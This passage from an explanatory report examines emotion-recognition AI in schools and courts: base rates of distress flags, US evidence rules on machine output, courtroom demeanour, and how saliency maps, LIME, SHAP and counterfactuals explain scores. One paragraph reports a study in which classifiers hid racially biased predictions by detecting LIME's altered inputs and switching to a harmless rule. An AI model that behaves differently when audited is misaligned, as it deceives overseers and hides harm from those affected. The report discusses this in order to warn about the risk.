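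Two smaller sources support this. *ClassMind* (2025) interviewed six high-school educators, who wanted AI feedback on lessons to be concrete, observable and quick to read, for example as video clips with timestamps. *Children's expressed emotions during playful learning games* (2024) planned to have pedagogues label emotions in videos of young children but couldn't recruit any. Several pedagogues independently said that only someone who knows the child can do this reliably.

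Teachers were not asked in any of these studies what they would want explained about an emotion score or a distress flag. Clinicians have rated different formats for a psychosis-risk tool, but there seems to be no similar study of teachers. For now, teachers' needs have to be inferred from what their job involves.

### Why most distress flags could be wrong

The most important thing to explain about distress flags may be how often they are right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a school has 1,000 students, of whom 50 are in serious distress. Its software catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950.

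| | In serious distress | Not in serious distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. If the school has 40 classes of 25, the average teacher gets three or four flags, and one of them is correct.

The vendor could still truthfully advertise the software as almost 90% accurate, since it classifies 895 of the 1,000 students correctly. Software that never flagged anybody would classify 950 correctly. Kieser and colleagues make the same point with an invented system that predicts who will fail a physics exam. It is 93% accurate, but it misses 20 of the 50 students who fail, and only 37.5% of its warnings are correct.

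Now suppose the software also produces a map of Dana's face, with her brow shaded red because it contributed most to the score. Even if the map correctly shows what produced the score, it doesn't show how likely the flag is to be right. If the school lent the software to a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients were in serious distress, and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 400 patients correctly and 50 wrongly, so about 89% of its flags would be right. The same video of Dana would produce the same map at the school and at the clinic.

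No improvement to the map would fix this, because the map depends only on one face and one model, and the difference between 30% and 89% comes from the other students. A sentence would help the teacher much more: "In schools like this one, about 3 in 10 flags are right."

A 30% chance that Dana is distressed is enough reason for a teacher to ask her quietly how she is, but it is a poor reason to call her parents and doesn't justify writing "distressed" in her file.

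Repeated checks also make it more likely that a student who is fine will be falsely flagged. If the software ran once a week and its mistakes were independent, about 65% of the students who were fine would get at least one false flag within ten weeks. In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster on the same students, so fewer students would be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly. A student could become known as a worry just because their face looks sad at rest.

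Ten distressed students in the example get no flag. Kieser and colleagues consider missed students the worst kind of error, and they recommend choosing a model by how many at-risk students it finds, even if its overall accuracy is lower. A teacher who was already worried about one of those ten shouldn't take the missing flag as reassurance.

Kieser and colleagues also say that an average isn't enough, because the teacher has to decide about one particular student. Developers could partly address this by reporting how often flags are right at each level of the score, or by showing when several models disagree. Such figures would still describe groups of similar students, and couldn't reflect that Dana's best friend moved away last week, which her teacher may know.

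### Adding what the teacher knows

In *Human Empathy as Encoder*, Zhao (2025) tries to put that kind of knowledge into the model. The idea came from special education, where classes are small and teachers know their students well. Zhao argues that depression questionnaires often fail to capture how these students really feel, and that their teachers lack the training to interpret what they write.

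In Zhao's design, the teacher reads something a student has written and rates it from 0 to 5 on each of the PHQ-9 questionnaire's nine topics, such as sleep and mood. A neural network then uses the text and the ratings to choose one of seven levels, from no depression to severe depression with a high risk of suicide.

The training data came from Reddit. Experts with special-education experience rated 200 posts and converted their ratings into severity levels. Given 20 of these as examples, a language model labelled about 30,000 more posts, which Zhao cut to about 17,500 to balance the levels. The finished network chose the right level 82.05% of the time, compared with about 73% for a version that simply joined the two inputs.

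That is less impressive than it sounds, because the severity levels were derived from the nine ratings, which the network also received. Part of its task was therefore to recover a rule that had already been applied. Zhao doesn't report how well the ratings predicted severity without the text. In almost all the data, a language model stood in for the teacher, so the result is little evidence of the value of a real teacher's empathy.

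Zhao presents the design as transparent because the teacher's contribution is visible, but this is only partly right. A colleague could ask why Dana got a 4 for sleep, but nobody can question "distress 0.80" in the same way or follow how the network combined the 4 with her essay. A teacher might also mistake the result for a second opinion when much of it is his own.

Zhao acknowledges that teachers may rate the same student differently and that the system still needs trials in real schools. The posts came mostly from young adults, and Zhao collected no data from minors. The study is best read as a proposal for recording what a teacher has noticed, and it provides no evidence yet that the system can assess a student like Dana.

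### A message Dana's teacher could use

Instead of "distress 0.80", the dashboard might show this invented message:

> Dana has typed nothing since 10:05 and has had her head down for most of that time. She usually types throughout this lesson. About 3 in 10 flags like this are right. You could ask her how the task is going.

The explanation begins with behaviour the teacher can check by looking at Dana. It also gives how long the behaviour has lasted, since fifteen quiet minutes call for a different response than three quiet weeks. Finally, it compares Dana's behaviour with her own habits, which is fairer to a student who always works with her head down.

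The message doesn't name a cause, because several would fit, and the teacher is better placed than the software to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What the teacher could check |
|---|---|
| Boredom | Has she already finished? |
| Tiredness | Is half the class slumping too? |
| Disability | Does her support plan mention this, or a need for breaks? |
| Home language | Does she start working once someone explains the task in other words? |
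| Distress | What does she say in private, and have other staff noticed anything? |

The suggested step should be small enough to do no harm if the flag is wrong. One of the teachers in Jin and colleagues' study took care to help students without drawing attention to them, so that they wouldn't lose face. A score on the classroom wall draws attention to them. If Dana says something worrying, her teacher should pass on her words to the school counsellor, who can do more with them than with a number.

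The same approach works with parents, who can do little with a figure of 0.80 except worry or argue. If the teacher tells them "Dana stopped working halfway through maths three times this week", they might explain that a new baby is keeping her awake.

They may also ask who can see the score and how long the school will keep it. At Niulanshan, one student feared that his score would eventually decide whether he got into his dream school. Most of his classmates didn't know about the system. Guo told Sixth Tone that the school would inform parents "when it's time to do so" because it wanted to avoid obstruction from reluctant families. The company's technician said it advised schools to ask for students' consent but could do nothing if the schools didn't ask.

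## What would a judge need explained?

A teacher can apologise for misreading a flag, but a judge's mistake can send someone to prison. The judge will also hear two sides argue about what Dana's score means. Suppose Dana has pleaded guilty to a theft and speaks at her sentencing. Her lawyer could offer "distress 0.80" as a sign of remorse. If she said the same words as a witness, the opposing lawyer could offer the same score as a sign that she was nervous because she was lying.

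A judge may have to decide whether the score is admissible as evidence, and to give reasons for any ruling that relies on it. Deciding admissibility requires error rates, validation studies and an account of the method. The reasons for a ruling have to be specific enough for the losing side to challenge on appeal. A vendor's validation file might get the score admitted, but it would contain nothing about Dana that the judge could cite as a reason.

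### What Rule 702 asks of an expert

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side calling an expert must show, as more likely than not, that the testimony will help the court, is based on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case.

To judge reliability, courts often start with the factors in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. Some states still prefer the older test from *Frye v. United States*, under which the only question is whether specialists generally accept the method. In that 1923 case, the court refused to hear the result of an early lie detector based on blood pressure.

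| Daubert factor | "Distress 0.80" as a sign of remorse | "Distress 0.80" as a sign of deceit |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | There is no known answer to test it against, only what the person or an observer reports | Researchers can tell volunteers to lie, but the volunteers have little to lose |
| Peer review and publication | Published work on distress or depression doesn't cover remorse | There is plenty of published work on detecting lies, much of it discouraging |
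| Known error rate | Nobody can calculate one without a known answer | It would have to come from people in Dana's position, with separate figures for liars and truthful people |
| Standards for using it | Somebody must fix the camera, software version and threshold beforehand | The same, and also who asks the questions and how |
| General acceptance | Psychologists still dispute what faces reveal about much simpler states | Most US courts exclude polygraph results or restrict them heavily |

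The factors aren't a checklist, so a judge can admit a method that fails one. But "distress 0.80" has a more basic problem than any single row of the table. Even if the software measured distress perfectly, someone would still have to infer remorse or deceit from it. Dana could be distressed because she is sorry, because she is afraid of prison or because her mother is crying in the courtroom. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

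Even if a deceit tool passed the test, the meaning of a flag would depend on how likely a lie was to begin with, as with the school's distress flags. The flag would also have to add information the judge didn't already have. If the software detected the same shaky voice the judge had noticed, the judge would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

### The witness who only pressed the button

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies, but it is much less clear what happens when nobody calls one. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A court officer could read out Dana's 0.80 in the same way.

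According to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 and released it for public comment in August 2025. Machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702, even when no expert presented it. The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

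Many critics thought "machine-generated evidence" was too broad a term and that the exception for "simple scientific instruments" was too vague. Some said the rule was premature, and others worried it would encourage lawyers to leave experts out. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has influenced the drafting, replied that "the status quo already allows this".

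In May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts. One required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires the side offering the evidence to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence" but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. This redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, drops the exception for instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

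The draft note that accompanies the rule is the closest thing in these documents to a list of what a judge would need explained. Applied to Dana, its main questions would be:

- Does the training data represent people like her? A model trained on adult volunteers may not work on a student.
- Did anyone validate the system in similar circumstances? Dana is speaking in a courtroom to someone who can punish her, which is unlike answering "How was your day?" on a phone.
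- What records does the system keep, and could an auditor get 0.80 again from the same recording? If the company has updated its model since then, the answer may be no.
- Have people independent of the developer tested it, and can Dana's side get access to do so?
- Has Dana's side received as much information about how and why it works as a human expert would have to disclose?

Under the note, if nobody can explain how a black-box system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method hasn't been shown to be reliable. But the party offering the evidence can get around "the problem of inexplicability" by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by presenting validation studies that show it rarely makes mistakes. The redraft therefore requires someone to explain why the court should trust the system, but not why Dana in particular got 0.80.

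### Could validation tests replace the expert?

Some commentators wanted to require an expert in every case. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could establish reliability without one, and that a fixed requirement might soon look outdated if AI systems became able to validate themselves. The committee's compromise favours using experts, and its note says the reliability standards will "ordinarily be impossible to meet" without one.

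The case for tests is strongest where the right answer is known. A laboratory can run a facial recognition program on thousands of photographs of people whose identities it has confirmed, then count the mistakes. An expert who explained the network's layers to the judge might add very little to that result. Requiring experts also costs money, which whoever offers the evidence has to pay. If the software could detect remorse, Dana's public defender still might not be able to afford an expert to explain it.

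Test results for an emotion score, though, need explaining. A judge with no training in the field may not realise that "90% accurate at detecting remorse" could mean only that the system agreed 90% of the time with strangers watching a video. An expert could point this out, and the other side could ask why it matters.

Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition that mostly represents corporations and the lawyers who defend them, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether evidence that meets the standard for admission can be meaningfully tested at trial with no sponsoring expert to cross-examine. Under the preferred redraft, an expert might persuade the judge beforehand and never appear before the jury. Roth read the word "provide" as allowing an expert to give an affidavit. The draft note acknowledges the concern about cross-examination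 and suggests that judges warn juries not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. A warning is better than nothing, but it doesn't tell jurors how wrong 0.80 is likely to be.

The committee also heard from people who disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, said it hadn't come up in court and that judges already had the powers they needed. The department would prefer to have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She didn't object to software that simply copies a phone, which may need no expert. She was concerned about software that also finds patterns in the contents or infers relationships between people. The same distinction applies to emotion AI, because labelling a video of Dana "distress" adds a conclusion to the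 record.

### What happened in October 2026

The committee did not hold a final vote on Rule 707 in May, but it agreed unanimously to take the preferred redraft to a small conference of technologists and lawyers at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports its own calculation that the rule, in any form, was now more than three years from taking effect.

The meeting took place in Boston on 15 October. It opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). The committee does not appear to have announced a decision to republish or abandon Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, which suggests that they are losing interest but have not formally dropped it. Bellin's abstract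 states that the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period". That seems too final, since the committee rewrote the rule after the comments and kept it on the agenda.

The May text is still a draft, so a federal judge who received Dana's score today would have to rely on the existing rules, including the general one that lets judges exclude evidence when its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

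### Loomis and the score in the sentencing file

Even if the committee adopted Rule 707, it wouldn't help Dana at her sentencing, because the Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply there. The federal sentencing guidelines require only that disputed information have "sufficient indicia of reliability to support its probable accuracy". An emotion score would therefore face its weakest test at sentencing, where it would also have the most influence because remorse matters more there than almost anywhere else in the law.

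*State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, concerned the use of a risk-assessment program in sentencing. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

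Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept secret how it weighed the inputs. The court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the information about himself that went into the program, much of which came from public records or his own answers, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

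The ruling barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the report to carry written warnings, including that the method is a trade secret, that the scores come from data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether the program treats minority offenders fairly. One of the judges, Shirley Abrahamson, added that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers.

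The Loomis decision is weak support for using emotion AI. COMPAS predicts an event, so researchers can wait a few years and count how many of the people it rated high-risk offended again. They can't check a finding of remorse this way, because remorse isn't an event. The court thought the process was fair mainly because Loomis could read through his answers and correct any that were wrong. That reason doesn't apply to Dana, who could do nothing useful with a list of 1,024 measurements of her voice.

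The written warnings are a good idea, but they are too vague. A judge who reads them learns that a score may be unreliable, but not how far to discount it. In Dana's case, a more useful warning would be "No study has compared this score with remorse", because a judge could respond by ignoring the score.

### Whom could Dana question?

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors had used sworn laboratory certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine, and the Supreme Court held that this right entitled the defendant to question the analysts.

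The Supreme Court extended the principle in *Smith v. Arizona* in 2024. An expert had told the jury about a drug test by relaying an absent analyst's work, and the court held that this could also violate the defendant's right to confront witnesses. Furman reports that lower courts are split on how far the decision goes, and that most seem to think it also stops an expert from relying on the absent analyst's report.

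But courts have generally not treated data that a machine produces by itself as a witness's statement. Dana could insist on questioning a human analyst who watched the video and wrote "she appears distressed", but if software produced "distress 0.80" with nobody involved, she might have no right to question anyone. Automating the inference would leave her with fewer protections, even though the software may well have learned from human annotators' labels.

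Bellin proposes to treat an AI system's output as hearsay when a witness repeats it in court. A witness generally can't repeat what another person said outside court to prove that it is true, and the same rule would apply to an officer repeating an AI's conclusion. According to Legal Theory Blog, Bellin thinks the existing hearsay framework is surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad. The rules committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

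Dana's lawyer would get further with an expert on the stand who knew the system. Useful questions might include:

- Who labelled the recordings that the system learned from, and what did they know about the speakers?
- How often do frightened or grieving people get 0.80?
- What other labels could the software have chosen?
- Did anyone run it on other recordings of Dana and leave out the results?

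A judge doesn't need to understand neural networks to ask how the prosecution chose its footage. If the prosecution analysed ten minutes of video and chose the worst thirty seconds, the judge would want to know that before hearing about feature attribution.

These rights mostly disappear at sentencing. Since 1949, US courts have let judges consider information from people whom the defendant never gets to question.

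### Reasons that somebody can attack

Federal judges must state in open court their reasons for a sentence, and they must state their findings of fact when they try a civil case without a jury. This lets an appeals court see whether the judge relied on something improper. Two invented passages from Dana's sentencing show how much the content of a judge's reasons matters.

> The court accepts that Dana is remorseful. The software rated her distress at 0.80.

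> Dana wrote to the shop's owner a week before the police contacted her, and she has repaid $400 of the $600. The court accepts that she is remorseful. It gives no weight to the software's score, because nobody has shown that the score measures remorse.

The prosecution could challenge the second passage by producing a letter with a later date or a bank statement showing no repayment. It could challenge the first only by commissioning a rival score. An explanation of the software, such as a chart giving 0.30 to her brow, would lengthen the first passage without making it easier to answer, because nobody could show whether a lowered brow is remorse.

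Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's findings about who was telling the truth. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, in 1985, the US Supreme Court explained that only the trial judge can notice the changes in demeanour and tone of voice that affect whether a listener believes a witness. The Court also warned that judges can't protect a finding from review just by calling it a matter of credibility. But if a score made the judge more inclined to disbelieve Dana, and the ruling stated only that she "was not a credible witness", the software would have influenced the part of the decision that is hardest to overturn. A judge who saw a score should therefore disclose it, even if it seemed to make no difference.

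It would be better still if the judge who decides the case never saw a score that wasn't fit to use. In a jury trial, the judge can keep bad evidence from the jury, but at a sentencing the same person has to read the score, rule that it is unreliable and then disregard it. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether American judges could do this in 2005 and found that they often struggled to disregard information they knew they shouldn't use. A court could avoid this problem by having a different judge rule on the score first.

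### Judges already read faces

Someone selling emotion AI to courts could fairly point out that judges and juries already infer emotion, with no known error rate. Under standard instructions, American jurors may consider a witness's manner while testifying. In 1998, when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, four justices endorsed the old saying that "the jury is the lie detector".

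The jury isn't a very good lie detector. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether somebody was lying. The participants were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also better at detecting lies they could hear than lies they could only see. In a 1991 experiment by Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan, a group of judges was right about 57% of the time.

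People have trouble detecting lies partly because they look for the wrong signs. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, the most common answer was that liars avoid eye contact. In a 2003 review, DePaulo and colleagues found practically no relationship between lying and eye contact.

Live testimony has a reasonable defence. Most of these experiments used short clips of strangers with little at stake, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. The law professor Max Minzner argued in 2008 that people detect lies much better when they know the context, as a judge usually does. A hesitation can be useful if it prompts a lawyer to ask about the date again and the answer turns out to be false, although the evidence is then the false answer rather than the hesitation.

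In a 2018 asylum case, the English judge George Leggatt warned that it is usually unreliable, and often dangerous, to infer from demeanour whether a witness is telling the truth. He recommended focusing on whether the account is consistent with itself and with known facts.

Remorse has been studied less than lying, and the law professor Susan Bandes has argued that there is no good evidence that anyone can reliably recognise it from a defendant's face or body. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the US Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction of David Riggins, whom the state had given heavy doses of an antipsychotic drug during his trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote separately that such drugs can flatten a defendant's reactions, and that a jury deciding on a death sentence may take this for a lack of remorse. Software that infers remorse from the face could make the same mistake, even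 if it measured the defendant's expressions accurately.

The human comparison is a good reason to rely less on demeanour, whether a person or a model is assessing it, so it helps the vendor less than it first seems. A model trained to match observers' impressions of remorse would put a number on the same impressions that the research has called into question.

### Melissa Lucio

A Texas Ranger's testimony against Melissa Lucio shows how an unexplained inference about emotion can affect a trial. Her two-year-old daughter Mariah died in February 2007, and Lucio said the girl had fallen down some stairs. That night, police questioned Lucio for about five hours. She said more than a hundred times that she had not killed her daughter before accepting responsibility for some of the injuries. The ranger told the jury that her slumped posture and failure to make eye contact had shown him she was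 hiding the truth. In 2008 the jury convicted her of murder, and she was sentenced to death.

Her lawyers wanted a psychologist to explain how a history of abuse could account for her passive manner and willingness to take the blame. The trial judge excluded most of that testimony, so the jury heard a police officer's interpretation of her posture but not the psychologist's alternative. In 2021 a federal appeals court voted ten to seven not to overturn the conviction, although several judges in the majority were troubled by the exclusion.

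Texas's highest criminal court stopped her execution in April 2022, two days before it was due, and sent the case back for a review of new evidence. In October 2024, trial-court judge Arturo Nelson found that she was actually innocent and recommended overturning the conviction. The higher court will make the final decision.

No software was involved. But if a program had rated Lucio "ashamed 0.80" from the video of her interrogation, the score could easily have seemed like independent support for the ranger, even though both relied on her lowered head. The judge would have needed a list of other reasons why a woman might look like that a few hours after her child's death, which the psychologist could have provided.

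### Lie detectors for lawyers

No published ruling appears to rely on an emotion AI score taken from a person's face or voice. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research projects and products, along with a few cases involving other bodily signals.

In 2015 Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues collected 121 short videos from real trials and trained software to tell lies from truth. It was 60% to 75% accurate, depending on what it analysed, and did better than people who watched the same clips. But the researchers relied partly on verdicts and exonerations to decide which clips showed lies, so a defendant whom a jury had wrongly convicted could be labelled a liar in the data. If the software then rated a similar defendant as deceptive, a court would be treating the earlier jury's mistake as new evidence.

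The American company Converus already sells EyeDetect, a test that uses a camera to record a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer true-or-false questions on a screen. A program then scores their honesty. Converus has claimed an accuracy of around 86%, but scientists who helped invent the test did much of the supporting research, so a judge would want to see results from independent researchers. In 2018 a court in New Mexico admitted an EyeDetect result as evidence. New Mexico is unusual in having a rule that lets judges admit polygraph tests, and a jury that hears a result doesn't have to base its verdict on it.

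In 2008 a judge in Pune, India, convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé, citing a brain-wave test among the evidence. Investigators had read statements such as "I bought arsenic" aloud while electrodes recorded her brain activity, and the software reported that she had "experiential knowledge" of the crime. A higher court granted her bail later that year, and in 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that investigators may not force such tests on anyone. The software was supposed to detect memories, not emotions, but the judge faced much the same problem, because Sharma's lawyers had no practical way to check its conclusion about her mind.

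Emotion AI may be easier to introduce in arbitration than in court. Arbitrators are private decision-makers chosen by the parties, usually for commercial disputes, and they aren't bound by a court's rules of evidence. A supporter could make three arguments for the software, though none is evidence that it would read a witness any better than the arbitrator does: the parties are free to agree to it, witnesses often appear by video anyway, and an arbitrator from another country may badly misread a witness's manner.

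The freedom that makes arbitration attractive also makes mistakes harder to fix, because the losing party usually can't appeal the arbitrators' findings of fact. It may be able to resist enforcement of the award under the 1958 New York Convention if it had no proper chance to present its case, and a secret credibility score would give it a decent argument. The witness may never have agreed to the analysis, because the agreement was between two companies. In its 2025 guideline on AI, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators tells arbitrators not to let software make their decisions.

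An arbitrator could perhaps use a score more safely as a prompt to ask another question, as long as everyone in the room knew about the score. If the software flagged Dana's answer about a delivery date, the arbitrator could ask her for the delivery note.

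## How do current tools explain an emotion inference, and are they faithful to the model?

An expert who testified about Dana's 0.80 would probably bring along an explanation that software had produced. There are four main kinds.

| Kind of explanation | What it might show for Dana (invented) |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | Her face, with the brow and mouth coloured red |
| Feature attribution | Brow 0.40, lip corners 0.20 |
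| Counterfactual | "With an average mouth, she would have scored 0.50" |
| Written rationale | "Her lowered brow and downturned mouth suggest distress" |

These four fit together, but that is poor evidence that any of them is faithful to the model. Most people expect a distressed face to have a lowered brow, so an explanation that mentions one will look right whatever the model did. Many researchers have checked only whether their explanations look right. In 2023 Johnson and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of interpretable emotion models, most of which judged their explanations by looking at a few examples.

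### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. The usual method for faces is Grad-CAM, from 2017. It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, and it has four steps:

1. The network processes Dana's photo. Its last convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, each recording where in the photo one learned pattern appeared.
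2. The software calculates how much the distress score would rise if the numbers in each grid went up slightly. The average for a grid becomes that grid's weight.
3. The software multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the result over the photo as a heat map.

This is quick but produces a coarse map. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. Its maps could show the important region of a hand but not the edges of individual fingers. On a photo of Dana's face, the crease between her eyebrows might fill one or two cells.

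Saliency maps fail mainly because they show where something mattered but not what it was. A red patch over Dana's brow could mean that the network responded to a lowered brow, to wrinkles or to the shadow of her fringe. Developers can still use the maps to catch gross mistakes. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a review, describes a comparison of three networks in which one gave weight to the edges of the image for certain emotions, which is a good reason to ask what was in the background of the training photos. *TrustSkin* (2025) used Grad-CAM to compare a model's maps for people with light, medium and dark skin. The comparison was made by eye on a few representative faces, so it could suggest unfair treatment but not measure it.

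Voice inferences are harder to explain because the heat map is laid over a spectrogram, which few therapists can read. To make these maps more useful, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025), in *Beyond saliency*, took the five most important 0.15-second moments in each recording and measured qualities such as their loudness and pitch. A therapist could then learn that the model had relied on a loud, high-pitched moment and play it back.

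They checked whether the moments highlighted by the maps matched what experts expect of each emotion, for example that angry voices are loud. This mostly tests whether the maps are plausible. If a model had learned to detect anger from the hum of a particular microphone, a faithful map would highlight the hum and fail the test, even though the therapist would need to know that the model relied on it.

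### LIME

LIME, introduced in 2016, explains a single output by fitting a simple model to many altered copies of the input. To explain Dana's photo, the software divides it into patches, makes perhaps a thousand copies with a random selection of patches greyed out in each, and records the classifier's score for every copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score based on which patches are visible, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. LIME uses each patch's weight in that sum as the measure of its importance.

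For text, the software removes words instead. *Explainable Transformer Models for Human Emotion Recognition* (2026) made 500 altered copies of each sentence and reported up to ten words. If Dana wrote "I'm fine, just so tired of everything", the output might be a bar chart with a long bar for "tired" and a short one pointing the other way for "fine".

LIME works on any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs, but it is slow. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of age bias in expression recognition, replaced it with a gradient-based map because LIME typically needed over 1,000 runs per image and the map needed only one.

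The more serious problem is that LIME relies on altered copies of the image. A network trained on whole faces may never have processed a face with a grey rectangle for a mouth, and its score for that image may have little to do with how it scores ordinary faces. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when somebody alters the input, and only if the model's training included alterations of that kind. LIME on an ordinary face classifier would usually fail the second condition.

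A dishonest developer could exploit this weakness. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that made racially biased predictions about real defendants but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked like one of LIME's altered copies. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless rule. An expert examining a vendor's software for Dana's lawyer would therefore want to test it on real recordings as well.

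### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its players. Shapley values use his method to divide a model's score among its features. SHAP, which CHiRPE uses for its charts, is the best-known software for estimating these values.

The value for feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

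The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out *i*. There are *n* features in total, and |S| is the number in the group. The term v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have their real values and all the others have baseline values, which stand in for "absent". The second bracket is therefore how much feature *i* changes the score when it joins the group. The first bracket weights that change by the chance that exactly the features in S come before *i* in a random ordering of all the features.

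Suppose Dana's model uses only two action units, a lowered brow and lowered lip corners. The software needs four scores, and it has to fill in the missing values from a reference face. The table shows the results when that face is an average one and when it is Dana's own face at rest.

| Dana's actual features included | Others from an average face | Others from Dana's resting face |
|---|---|---|
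| Neither | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Brow only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Lip only | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Shapley value of the brow** | **0.40** | **0.05** |
| **Shapley value of the lip** | **0.20** | **0.15** |

With two features, the weight is always one half. Against the average face, the brow adds 0.30 if it comes first (0.50 − 0.20) and 0.50 if it comes second (0.80 − 0.30), so its value is their average, 0.40. The lip adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.20. Against Dana's resting face, the brow adds 0.05 in either order and the lip adds 0.15.

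Both columns use the same model, photo and output, but the order of importance is reversed. In this example, Dana's brow sits low even when she is relaxed, so it is the main difference between her and the average person but hardly distinguishes this moment from the rest of her day.

Both columns are correct. The first explains why Dana scored higher than most people would, and the second explains why she scored higher than she usually does. A therapist nearly always wants the second, which requires a recording of Dana at rest that the software may not have. Neither set of Shapley values shows that Dana's resting face scores 0.60 when nothing is wrong. A judge should probably learn that resting score before hearing how her brow affected the result.

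Shapley values always add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score, a property called completeness. In Dana's table they add up to 0.60 in one column and 0.20 in the other. Integrated Gradients, a related method that adds up the model's sensitivity at many points between a baseline and the real input, is also complete. Completeness doesn't guarantee that an attribution is accurate, since both columns of the table are complete but a different feature matters more in each. *Explainable Transformer Models for Human Emotion Recognition* nevertheless treats completeness as an assurance of accuracy. The study's own baseline for Integrated Gradients was a list of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any sentence, neutral or otherwise.

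Exact values are also hard to compute because each extra feature doubles the number of groups. Seventeen action units would need 131,072 scores, so software usually estimates the values from a sample, which adds some error.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, much as the EU's Court of Justice suggested.

If the model takes action units, the software makes small changes to Dana's measurements, reruns the model each time and keeps the smallest change that brings the score below a chosen threshold. If the model takes whole photos, a second network has to generate a new version of Dana's face, which the software adjusts until the classifier's label changes. The user then sees the original and generated faces side by side.

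Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered input, which is a big advantage over a heat map. Counterfactuals can also expose strange rules. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) examined a classifier that sorted faces into young and old, and noted that many of the altered "old" faces were frowning. Testing confirmed that a frown could change the label from young to old. A heat map of the same face might have highlighted only the forehead, without showing that the frown mattered.

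The main failure is that many different changes would usually alter an output, but the user sees only one. Suppose a clinic follows up every score above 0.60. In the average-face column, giving Dana an average mouth would have lowered her score to 0.50, and an average brow would have lowered it to 0.30. Either change would have put her below the threshold. A report that mentioned only her mouth would be true, but her therapist might reasonably conclude that her brow didn't matter.

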